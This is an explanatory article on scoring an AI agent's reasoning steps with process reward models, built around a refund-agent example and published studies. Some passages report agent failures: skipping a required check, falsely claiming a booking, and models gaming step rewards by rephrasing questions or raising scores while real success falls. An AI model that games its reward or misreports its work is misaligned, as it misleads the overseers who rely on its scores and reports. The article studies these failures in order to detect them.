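# Scoring an AI agent's reasoning steps and feeding the scores back into the system

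## From a reasoning step to a score to a changed system

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, act as well as write. The model might generate a request to search a database, run some code or send an email. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

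Step scoring is a way to supervise AI agents. A person or a second model rates each step the agent took as well as the end result. Developers then use the ratings to change the agent's notes, its instructions, or the model itself.

Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and wants the money back. Shop policy allows a refund once the customer has shown the damage, for example in a photograph. The agent's run has five steps:

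1. It looks up the order.
2. It reads the refund policy.
3. It accepts the customer's claim of damage without checking it.
4. It issues the refund.
5. It reports success.

The final message is true, since the money did go out. The fault is in step 3, so anyone who reads only step 5 will miss it. The lamp may well have been broken, but in that case the agent was right by luck, and it will pay the next customer just as readily.

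### Trajectories, steps and scores

A run's trajectory is the full record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and what it observed in return. The reasoning part is called the chain of thought. It is text that a model writes before it acts or answers, and users often don't see it. Before step 3, it might say, "Customer reports damage, policy covers damage, go ahead with refund."

A step is one scored unit of the trajectory. Where one step stops and the next begins is not obvious in free-flowing text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, count this among the difficulties of training a step evaluator, and describe methods that merge neighbouring steps and one that places the cuts according to the model's confidence. Agents make the cutting easier, because every action gets a reply and the reply is a natural place to stop.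 In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which deals with agents that analyse data, a step $\tau_t$ consists of a piece of reasoning $z_t$, the action $a_t$ that it led to, and the observation $o_t$ that came back. The evaluator receives that step together with the task $u$ and everything that happened before:

$$h_t = (u, z_0, a_0, o_0, \ldots, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}), \qquad r_t \sim R_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, \tau_t)$$

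Here $R_\theta$ is the evaluator and $r_t$ is the step score. The score for the whole run is usually the sum or mean of the step scores, which loses information about individual steps. If the refund run earns 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, its mean is 0.8, which looks like a decent run with a small flaw. The zero is more useful because it shows that the problem is in the third step.

An outcome score, by contrast, rates only the final result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes what an agent writes at the end from the state it leaves behind. For example, a travel agent may announce that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Checking the database catches the false claim, but it does not catch the refund agent, because the refund really exists.

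The same guide outlines checks for a very similar refund task. They test whether the ticket is closed and the refund processed, whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the amount under a limit and sent a confirmation, and whether it finished within ten turns. A language model also rates the agent's empathy, explanation and use of the policy. An agent could skip the damage check and still pass nearly all of these. Only the rating for policy use could catch the omission, and only if the model notices that the policy required proof.

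Even so, Anthropic advises developers that grading the result is often better than grading the path. Its engineers found that tests that require specific tool calls in a fixed order break too easily, since agents keep finding valid routes the test's designer had not anticipated. This is a good argument against scoring steps by a fixed script, but a weaker one against judging whether each step was sound given what came before it. For example, a refund agent that confirmed the damage from the courier's report without asking for a photograph should get full marks for step 3.

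The evaluator is whatever gives the score. It can be a person, a process reward model (a model trained specially to score steps), or a judge model (a general language model only prompted to score them). Ordinary code can handle the parts that need no judgement, such as checking whether the refund was within the limit.

### The loop

As the agent runs, the software around it logs the trajectory. A program then splits the log into steps, and the evaluator reads each step in context and returns a score, often with a reason. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, the documentation for a product feature now listed under the company's legacy interfaces, describes this stage as assigning structured scores or labels to the log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps.

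The scores then go into a structured record, which in the simplest case is a table with one row per step. The row for the refund agent's third step might hold the run number, the step's text, a score of 0.1, the reason "no evidence of damage requested", and the version of the evaluator that scored it. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, kept a much smaller record, with only the situation the agent was in, the action it took, and an estimate of how well runs tended to go from there.

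The record is then used to change part of the system before the next run. The smallest change is to external memory, a store of text outside the model that the agent can consult while it works. In the lamp example, the store might gain a note to ask for a photograph before accepting a damage claim. A developer or another model can instead write the same rule into the instructions, the standing text that the model receives at the start of every run.

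The deepest change is to the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine what it writes. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on selected examples, such as trajectories in which the agent did check the damage. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how language models learn from scores, draws its main distinction between methods that update the weights and those that don't, and recommends the latter especially where fine-tuning is infeasible or too expensive.

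Scores can be used without changing the agent. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) lists improving performance with extra computation at run time, monitoring agents while they run, and diagnosing failures. Choudhury, for instance, had an agent draft 16 replies at each turn and act on the highest-scoring one.

### What can run all the time, and what has to wait

Logging can run continuously, and so can scoring if the evaluator is cheap and fast enough. The evaluator could then score the refund agent's third step before the fourth begins, in time to stop the refund. The system can save a memory note after a single run, but a wrong note will mislead the agent on the next run.

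Developers usually change instructions and weights in batches, because one bad run is weak evidence for changing how the agent treats every customer, and a new version needs testing before it replaces the old one. For human review, Anthropic suggests sorting through user feedback constantly, reading a sample of trajectories every week, and reserving systematic studies with human raters for tasks that need them, such as checking judge models against people.

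OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* gives a worked example of using scores to change an agent's instructions. The agent summarises about 70 sections of a regulatory document for an injectable compound. Four graders score each summary: one looks for the exact chemical names, one checks the length, one measures similarity to the source text, and the last is a judge model. The system rewrites the instructions and tries them until the combined score passes a threshold, such as 0.8, or it reaches a retry limit, such as ten runs. A version that passes becomes the new baseline. If none passes within the limit, engineers get an alert. The example shows how scores feed back into the system, but its graders score finished summaries, not reasoning steps.

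OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, from May 2026, starts from full trajectories instead. It takes five logged runs of an agent that reviews a fictional company for a buyer and adds comments from a person and a model. It then turns the comments into tests that developers can rerun, and gives a ranked list of changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers can approve each change, which OpenAI describes as the common starting point, or let the pipeline merge and deploy changes by itself.

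Updating an agent's weights takes far more data. Choudhury trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, to play ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Each round began with 10,000 runs, which supplied the training data for a process reward model. The agent then trained against that model's scores. After three rounds, the agent's success rate on unfamiliar games had risen from 64.9% to 88.1%. The reward model had to be retrained each round because it had learned from runs of an earlier version of the agent. When the agent trained too long against one fixed reward model, its scores kept rising while its actual success rate fell from 82% to 70%. This is a small case of feedback drift, the term used here for a gap between scores and quality.

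### From school mathematics to agents with tools

Researchers scored reasoning steps in arithmetic long before anyone scored them in tasks such as handling refunds. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers. They describe it as the first comprehensive comparison of the two in a natural-language task. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers.

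One version of the model learned from final answers alone. It started with five worked examples in its prompt, generated 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained on those that ended in the right number, regardless of the steps. Another version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, which counts as feedback on steps because the model learns to reproduce every line.

The researchers also built two evaluators. They trained the first to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. For the second they needed human labels. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning one that contained wrong information or that had to be undone before the right solution was reachable. Every step before that point counted as correct and every step from there on as incorrect.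 After cleaning, this gave 1,560 labelled solutions and 9,856 step labels. (On this scheme steps 3, 4 and 5 of the refund run would all count as incorrect.)

Each model then produced 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or an evaluator chose among them. Uesato and colleagues reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error is the share of *correctly answered* problems whose working contains at least one wrong step, as judged by people.

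| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Evaluator trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Evaluator trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Evaluator trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

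The two kinds of feedback lead to nearly the same accuracy on final answers, but an answer requires only a few tokens of supervision per problem (a token is a word or part of one), while a worked solution requires hundreds. The difference is in the reasoning. One problem asked how many masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model that had learned from answers alone correctly found six a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12.

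The measured rate of reasoning errors is noisy. The 19.8% is an average over raters. It falls to 7.9% if both raters must agree that there was an error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. For worked solutions, the same range is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap a good deal.

The paper's lowest error rates, 12.7% on answers and 3.4% on reasoning, came from a model trained first on worked solutions and then against the evaluator that had been trained only on final answers. That evaluator's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the evaluator than working out the answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Refunds are different because skipping the check is the quickest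 way to close the ticket and please the customer, so an evaluator trained on closed tickets would not learn to mark it down.

The evaluator's scores also helped decide when the model should not answer. When the model could decline the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) scaled up the human labelling of steps, still in mathematics. OpenAI wrote in its post about the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, that it was unknown how broadly the results would apply to other fields.

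Since 2025 researchers have been testing this with agents. Choudhury explains why agents are harder. In mathematics, the state after a step is the old text plus the new line, while an agent's action goes into an environment that may respond in ways nobody can list beforehand. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) and *AgentProcessBench* (2026), released two months apart in early 2026, test evaluators of tool-using agents, and each claims to be the first of its kind. *AgentProcessBench* has step labels from human annotators. Such labels are scarce for agents, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* attributes to their cost. In September 2026, *PRO-Step* (2026), which applies step scores to systems that look up documents as they reason, described research on process reward models as still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct.

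For most agent actions, logic does not determine whether the action is correct. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the correctness of a single action in an agent's run is not clear-cut, and evaluators have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. The refund agent's outcome was good, at least as far as the shop's database shows, so such an estimate could give step 3 a high score.

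## What a step score measures: correctness, progress or quality

Whether the refund agent's third step deserves a low score depends on what the score measures. A correctness score measures whether a step is valid given the task and the steps before it. A progress score measures whether the step made success more likely. A rubric scores several qualities separately, such as the agent's use of evidence and its timing. The same step can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a developer who finds "0.3" in a log can learn very little from it without knowing which measure was used.

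### Correctness, value and progress

Correctness looks backwards. Step 3 skips the proof that the policy requires, so it is wrong, whatever happens afterwards.

Value and progress look forwards. The value of a prefix (the run up to a given point) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there. A program can estimate it by restarting the agent from that point several times and counting the successes. Suppose success means that the customer got the refund and that the agent saw evidence of the damage before paying. After step 2, 6 of 8 restarts succeed. After step 3 only 2 of 8 do, namely the two in which the agent has second thoughts and asks for a photograph. The value $V$ has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25, and progress is the difference:

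$$\text{progress}_t = V_t - V_{t-1} = 0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$$

Eight restarts give only a rough estimate. The standard error is about 0.15 on each value and 0.22 on the difference.

If success required only that the shop's database show a refund, the same step might raise the agent's success rate from 6 in 8 to 8 in 8, a progress score of +0.25. A correctness score avoids this problem, but it requires an evaluator that can determine whether the step was valid.

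Developers often train an evaluator on either value or correctness and use it as if it measured the other. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that an evaluator trained on restarts learns value, even if its developers call it a correctness checker. A restart can reach the right answer from a wrong step, or miss it from a right one. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained one evaluator on 860,000 examples labeled by restarts and another on 264,000 examples labeled by people. They tested both on finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, using F1, a measure that combines success at locating errors with success at clearing error-free solutions. The evaluator with human labels scored 56.5 and the one with restart labels 40.1. When the task was to pick the best of eight solutions,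 the evaluator with restart labels did slightly better, with 65.9% correct answers against 64.9%, though a simple majority vote beat both at 66.2%. The gap in finding errors is much larger, and it matters to a developer who wants to know which step to fix.

### Hard cases

*AgentProcessBench*, the test set with human step labels, takes a middle way between correctness and progress. Its annotators give +1 to a step that is correct and moves the task forward, 0 to a reasonable step with little effect, and −1 to a wrong or harmful one. Here is how some awkward steps in the refund task would fare:

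| Step | Correctness | Progress | Label under the rules of *AgentProcessBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the customer's request | Valid | About 0 | 0 |
| Opens the wrong order, then notices and opens the right one | Wrong, then valid | Down, then back up | −1, then +1 |
| Looks up the same order a second time | Valid | About 0 | 0 |
| Pays, after accepting the unproven claim | Valid if the claim stands | Below 0 | −1 |
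| Searches for a courier's report that turns out not to exist | No clear answer | Slightly up or down | 0 |

The payment follows correctly from an earlier error. Judged on its own, it is fine, since a customer with a damaged lamp should get a refund. *AgentProcessBench* nevertheless gives −1 to every later step that depends on an error, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. The progress score divides the blame differently. Accepting the claim took away 0.5, and paying takes away the remaining 0.25, because after that the agent can no longer ask for proof before the money goes out. If step 4 had been a harmless note in the customer's file, its progress score would have been about zero.

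Repaired mistakes cause trouble for any scheme that stops at the first error. The human labels in PRM800K, a large collection of scored mathematical solutions from OpenAI, do stop there. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that current models often notice and fix their own errors. Their evaluator estimates two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that the step breaks reasoning that was sound so far, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs reasoning that was not. The probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is sound after step $t$ is then

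$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose a sound run reaches a step with a break probability of 0.9, so $p$ drops from 1 to 0.1. The next step corrects the mistake, with a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05, and $p$ recovers to about 0.82. Without the repair term, $p$ would stay below 0.1 for the rest of the run. When this evaluator guided a search through possible solutions, the results were 5.6% better on average than with the Qwen team's evaluator. However, its training data was mathematical, and a written step in mathematics can always be retracted.

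An agent can undo some mistakes but not others. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then uses the back button to recover. The click was wrong, but it barely changed the agent's chance of success. An email sent to the wrong person usually can't be taken back. Progress scores can reflect how much harm a mistake does, while a right-or-wrong label marks both of these steps as equally wrong.

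Xi and colleagues also describe an agent that must log in before it can post a comment on a page. Going to the login page takes it away from the page it needs, so a crude measure of distance to the goal would give the step a lower score, but an accurate estimate of the agent's chance of success would not. This is the main appeal of progress scores for tool calls, many of which have no clear correct answer to check against.

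Redundant steps raise the opposite worry, that an agent could get credit for padding. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewards a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the right answer above its previous highest level, so repeating a finding gets no reward. This rule suits a method for shortening mathematical reasoning, but it would be a poor one for £5,000 refunds, where a shop may want a second check even if the first is nearly always right.

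### Whose chance of success?

A strong agent can succeed from a point where a weak one would fail, so the progress a step makes depends on which agent continues from there. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argue in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) that when progress scores are used as rewards, they should be estimated with a different agent from the one being trained, which they call the prover. Their work is on mathematics and predates most research on step scores for agents, but the argument applies to agents too.

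Scoring a step by progress, the change it makes in the chance of success, avoids a problem with scoring it by value, the chance of success after the step. Suppose a search is comparing two partial solutions, one more promising than the other. The next step in the more promising solution lowers its chance of success by 0.05, and the next step in the other raises its chance by 0.20. A search that ranks by value may still keep the first and discard the second, because the first started from a better position.

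Measuring progress with the model in training has two problems. Reinforcement learning on final results already strengthens each step according to how much it raises that model's own chance of success, so adding the same quantity as an extra reward doesn't change the training update. And on hard tasks, a weak model fails from almost any point, so nearly every step gets a progress score close to zero.

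Progress is also close to zero under a very strong prover, because it succeeds after almost any step, even one that merely restates the question. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded value under a strong prover instead of progress, the models they trained learned to rephrase the question without ever solving it.

A useful prover's scores must therefore separate the trainee's good steps from its bad ones, and must not rank steps in the opposite order from the trainee's chances of success. One simple way to get such a prover is to give the trainee $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them works. If the trainee's chance is $p$, the prover's is $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose a good step on a hard problem raises the trainee's chance from 0.02 to 0.10. With $K=4$, the prover's chance rises from 0.08 to 0.34, so the step scores +0.27 instead of +0.08. On an easier problem, too many attempts can make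 good and bad steps score almost the same. If a bad step lowers the trainee's chance from 0.75 to 0.25, a prover with 32 attempts succeeds almost every time both before and after it, so the step scores close to zero.

Setlur and colleagues did not replace the outcome with progress. The reward for a step was

$$Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the trainee's chance of success after the step, $A^{\mu}$ is progress under the prover, and $\alpha$ sets how much progress counts. They tested this on competition mathematics with Google's Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Search guided by the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome evaluator. In reinforcement learning the gain over outcome rewards was more than 6%, and the models needed between a fifth and a sixth as many samples to learn. Four attempts worked better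 than 2 or 32 for the smallest model's prover. More surprisingly, the 9-billion model was a better prover for the 27-billion model than the 27-billion model itself. This fits the theory, since what counts is whether the prover can tell steps apart.

### Promise and progress in AgentPRM

Xi and colleagues brought the same distinction to agents in November 2025. They use "promise" for the value after an action, and "progress" for the change in value from one action to the next. Their evaluator outputs a single number $M_t$, an estimate of promise. Training penalises errors in that number and errors in its changes:

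$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t-\hat{Q}_t\big)^2 + \beta\big[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat{Q}_t-\hat{Q}_{t-1})\big]^2$$

Here $\hat{Q}_t$ is the target value from the training data, and $\beta$, set to 1 in the paper, controls the weight on progress. The refund run, where value fell from 0.75 to 0.25, shows what the second term adds. Evaluator A estimates 0.65 and then 0.15, while evaluator B estimates 0.65 and then 0.35. Each is off by 0.1 both times, so the first term is the same for both. But A's estimates fall by the correct amount, 0.5, while B's fall by only 0.3, so the second term penalises only B.

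The researchers tested the evaluator on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product, BabyAI, a grid world with doors and keys, and TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items. At each turn the search kept the eight best partial runs and tried eight continuations of each. With a 3-billion-parameter model as the agent, the results were:

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
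|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on expert runs, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with an outcome evaluator | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a promise-only evaluator | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The BabyAI column gives average reward, and the others give the success rate in percent. With only about 100 tasks in each test, the lead on BabyAI is too small to be meaningful, but the lead on WebShop is large. Measuring progress accounts for only part of the WebShop lead, because the promise-only evaluator also learned from cruder labels, which gave every step the result of the whole run. A cleaner comparison removed only the progress term from AgentPRM, and performance fell under every search method tested.

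None of this tests Setlur and colleagues' claim about provers. Xi and colleagues estimated values from the agent's own runs, with no separate prover, and their search ranked actions by promise. In reinforcement learning, they used the final step's score as the reward for the whole run. Progress helped train a better evaluator, but they never directly rewarded the agent for it.

### Rubrics and the structured record

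A progress score of −0.5 shows that something went wrong at step 3 but not what. A rubric can help with that. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Is Not Reasoning*, used one to compare search agents, which answer questions by querying a collection of documents. One agent received the history of its run as text and another received it as an image, which takes fewer tokens. A judge model gave each run between 0 and 2 on five dimensions:

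- Evidence uptake: did the agent use the key facts it had found?
- Entity and relation tracking: did it keep people and their relationships straight?
- Query progression: did each search go after the missing fact?
- Stopping calibration: did it stop searching at the right time?
- Answer grounding: did the evidence support the answer?

The agent with text history averaged 6.30 out of 10, and the one with image history averaged 5.51. The separate scores are more informative than these averages. The gap was 0.23 points on entity tracking and only 0.07 on stopping, so a developer would start with how the image-history agent keeps track of people.

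These five scores describe whole runs. For individual steps, the judge recorded only how much evidence the agent had so far and whether each search was useful or redundant. A developer can score a single step on the same dimensions, but some won't be relevant to it. *AdaRubric* (2026) therefore attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to every score, and the confidence is low when the step has little to do with the dimension.

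One of Fan and colleagues' questions asked for the birth date of John Jacob Astor VI's mother. The first search named her as Madeleine Talmage Force, but it also returned a passage about Nancy Astor. The agent with image history then searched for the birth date of Viscountess Astor, and got the answer wrong. A record for that second search might look like this, with invented scores:

| Field | Entry |
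|---|---|
| Step number | 2 |
| Evidence before the step | Partial |
| Evidence uptake | 0 |
| Entity and relation tracking | 0 |
| Query progression | 0 |
| Stopping calibration | 2 |
| Answer grounding | Blank (no answer yet) |
| Error type | Entity drift |
| Rationale | The first search named Madeleine Talmage Force as the mother; this query is about someone else. |
| Confidence | 0.9 |
| Evaluator version | Judge model 3, rubric 1, prompt 4 |

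An overall score for the step would not show that the agent was right to keep searching but wrong about whom to search for. Error types let a developer count how often each fault occurs across thousands of runs, and the rationale lets a person check the reasoning behind the score. The evaluator version is easy to forget, but without it nobody can tell whether scores rose because the agent improved or because the evaluator scored more leniently.

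Software can reject badly formed records from a judge. Fan and colleagues required the judge to classify every search exactly once, as useful or redundant. Of 2,800 cases, 2,795 had valid scores for the runs but only 2,667 had valid entries for the steps. They had no human ratings to compare with the judge's, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

Their counts of error types also complicate the case against redundant steps. The judge flagged redundant confirmation 832 times for the agent with text history and 433 times for the agent with image history. Yet the agent with text history succeeded slightly more often and gave fewer premature answers (645 against 946). This doesn't prove that extra checks help, but a rubric that penalizes them heavily could teach an agent to answer too soon.

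### Where one step ends

All of these scores depend on how a program divides the run into steps, and researchers have no agreed way of doing it. *TRACES* (2026) lists four main approaches, from cutting at every sentence to having a model choose the cuts. Zhang and colleagues cut at blank lines, a common choice. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), this breaks up connected thoughts and produces too many steps in long reasoning, so its method removes the line breaks and has a language model divide the text again by meaning. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cuts where the model is unsure of its next word, on the theory that it is making a decision there.

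*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that evaluators penalise valid partial steps merely because the reasoning was split at an awkward point in a sentence.

The way a program divides an agent's work into steps affects the scores, even when the divisions are sensible. Progress adds up across steps, so if the agent opens the wrong order (−0.3) and then the right one (+0.3), a program that treats both actions as one step will record zero progress, and the mistake won't appear in the log. Correctness scores have the opposite problem, because one bad line can get a long block of good reasoning marked incorrect. Ending a step at each action avoids the worst of this for agents, but the text before an action can still mix good and bad reasoning. The refund agent's third step, for example, might contain an accurate summary of the policy followed by a decision to ignore it.

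### Combining the scores

A developer usually needs a single number for each run to choose between runs or decide whether one is good enough. Suppose an evaluator gives the five steps of the refund run correctness scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, and the shop accepts runs that score at least 0.5.

| Rule | Score for the run | Accepted at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.746 | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.30 | No |
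| Product | 0.15 | No |
| Geometric mean | 0.69 | Yes |
| Last step | 0.90 | Yes |

The run passes when its step scores are combined using the mean or the geometric mean (here, the fifth root of the product), but fails under the minimum or the product. Scoring the run by its last step alone gives it an excellent mark.

The mean lets good steps offset a bad one, and a single bad step lowers it less as runs get longer. If a program split each of the other four steps in two and the halves kept their scores, the mean would rise to 0.80, while the minimum would stay at 0.30. *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) identifies a related problem in questions about tables, where irrelevant steps count as much as decisive ones. Giving more weight to the final steps improved accuracy by 1.1 to 4.6 points on four test sets. That weighting would be wrong for the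 refund run, whose fault is in the middle.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct, and errors are independent, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct. But the product penalises length. Fourteen steps scoring 0.95 each have a product of 0.49, so a long run with no obvious fault fails the threshold. The product can also reward leaving out steps. Deleting step 2, in which the agent reads the refund policy, raises the product from 0.151 to 0.159 if the other scores stay the same, but lowers the geometric mean from 0.69 to 0.63.

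To measure how much this matters in practice, Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, took sets of 32 solutions to mathematical problems, deleted a step from one solution, had the evaluator score it again, and checked whether the choice of best solution changed. In all 14 comparisons, which covered seven evaluators and two collections of problems, the choice changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points, though it was small for the Qwen team's evaluator. This difference did not show up in accuracy on the original solutions. With the Qwen evaluator, the two rules each picked 447 correct answers on 500 school problems, but they picked different solutions 121 times. A developer who looks only at final answers could switch rules without noticing that the agent's reasoning had changed.

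The minimum is the natural rule when one bad step is enough to disqualify a run. *AdaRubric* recommends it for safety-critical tasks. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) adopts it for mathematics, where one error invalidates a proof, even though the mean did slightly better in its tests. For refunds it is probably the right choice too. The drawback is that a single mistake by the evaluator can sink a good run. If an evaluator wrongly fails 2% of sound steps, and does so independently, a faultless run of 50 steps has a 64% chance of failing. The minimum therefore works best for short runs, or for the few steps where a mistake would be expensive. (Used as a training reward, the minimum also has different effects from the sum.)

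The rule for combining step scores has to suit the kind of score. Zhang and colleagues found that the product and the minimum worked better for evaluators trained to judge correctness, while the score of the last step worked better for those trained on restarts. This makes sense because a score based on restarts already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying these scores would count doubt about an early step repeatedly.

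## Small evaluator models: how they are built and run

Most evaluators of reasoning steps are language models, and many are small. A model with 3 to 14 billion parameters fits on one large graphics processor, which makes it practical to score every step of every run, even when the agent is several times bigger. These evaluators use quite different scoring methods, and faults in their training labels carry over into their scores.

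### How an evaluator produces a score

The design that needs the least computation is a classifier. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from an ordinary language model. At each token, such a model computes a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and a final layer uses the list to predict the next token. They replaced that layer with two small layers that together output a single number, and took the number at the last token of each step as its score. A classifier like this would process the refund run once and produce five scores.

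Another version leaves the model's structure alone. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, reserved two special tokens, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential", and trained the model to predict one of them after each step. If the model gives the two tokens raw scores of $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$, the step score is

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_+}}{e^{\ell_+}+e^{\ell_-}}$$

Raw scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give $p = 0.82$. Training reduces a loss of $-\ln p$ when the step is labeled good and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is labeled bad. In this example, the loss is 0.20 if the step is good and 1.70 if it is bad, because the loss is larger when the model is confident and wrong.

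Unlike a classifier, a generative evaluator writes a rationale before giving its verdict. For the refund agent's third step, it might write, "The policy requires proof of damage, and the agent has not asked for any", followed by "incorrect". Software can record the verdict as 0 or 1, average the verdicts from several attempts, or use the probability the model assigned to the verdict word. *StepWiser* (2025) trains this kind of judge on step labels derived from verified final answers.

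Rationales take longer to produce, and they don't always make the verdicts better. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained the same 14-billion-parameter model with and without them. On ProcessBench, the error-finding test on which the Qwen team had compared its evaluators, the version with rationales scored 65.7 and the one without scored 67.5. The version with rationales did better in reinforcement learning. A developer who wants to read the reasons may still find rationales worth the extra time.

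A judge model needs only a prompt containing the trajectory, a rubric and instructions, and software extracts the score from its reply. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) mentions that the developers of the search agent Atom-Searcher used a 30-billion-parameter model to score steps without training it for the task. The paper objects that a number alone doesn't tell an agent how to fix a complex flaw, an objection that applies equally to a classifier's score.

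Small judge models can be poor substitutes for trained evaluators. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM* (unrelated to AgentPRM, despite the name), compared several evaluators on nine agent tasks. An agent with 8 billion parameters made five attempts at each task and an evaluator of the same size picked one. The average results were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no evaluator | 52.7 |
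| Untrained judge model | 52.1 |
| Evaluator trained only on the results of whole runs | 54.7 |
| Evaluator trained on step values | 61.5 |

The untrained judge did well on some tasks and badly on others. When the agent had to query weather, film and academic databases, it scored 83.1 with the untrained judge, slightly above its 82.1 with the evaluator trained on step values. In simulated science experiments, the untrained judge lowered the agent's score from 48.5 to 29.3. Xia and colleagues suggest that untrained judges cope better when the task is simple and there are fewer possible actions.

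The evaluator trained on whole runs works in an unusual way. It has no output for scores. Instead, a program compares the trained model $\pi_\theta$ with an untrained copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and measures how much training changed the probability of the agent's action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If training raised the probability of asking for a photograph from 0.2 to 0.4, that action would score $\beta \ln 2$, or about $0.69\beta$, where $\beta$ sets the scale. Scoring actions this way avoids the work of labelling steps, but it did much worse than training on step values.

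### An evaluator that looks things up

None of these designs helps much when the evidence for a step lies outside the trajectory. In medicine, for instance, a claim that a drug is safe for a patient can be fluent, consistent with everything before it, and false. Sohn, Sternal and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Agents for Steering Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, therefore gave the evaluator a search tool. The model that answers the question never sees the documents, and its weights stay fixed. The process works as follows:

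1. The answering model extends each of four partial answers in 16 ways, which makes 64 candidates.
2. For each candidate, a search program forms a query from the question and the last two steps. It searches medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and other references, and keeps the 64 most relevant documents.
3. The evaluator, with 4 billion parameters, reads the question, the reasoning so far and the documents. It scores the latest step by comparing the probabilities of the tokens "1" (correct) and "0" (incorrect).
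4. The program adds up the step scores for each candidate, keeps the four highest totals and starts again.

The evaluator can also use a second output to decide whether a step needs a search. To train this decision, the researchers had a 235-billion-parameter model judge each step with and without documents. They measured the change in its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "correct" to that of "incorrect". If the documents raised the probability of "correct" from 0.6 to 0.9, the log-odds would rise from 0.41 to 2.20, a change of 1.79. The researchers labeled a step "search" if the change, in either direction, was larger than the median. For the main results, the evaluator searched at every step instead of using this output. In a separate experiment, searching less usually lowered accuracy, though some settings matched constant searching with fewer searches.

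On MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 72.7% correctly by itself. A majority vote over 64 of its answers raised this to 74.8%, or 76.7% if the model could read the documents. When the trained evaluator guided the model, it scored 81.9%. With the same evaluator before training, it scored 74.4% without documents and 76.7% with them, so most of the gain required training as well as search.

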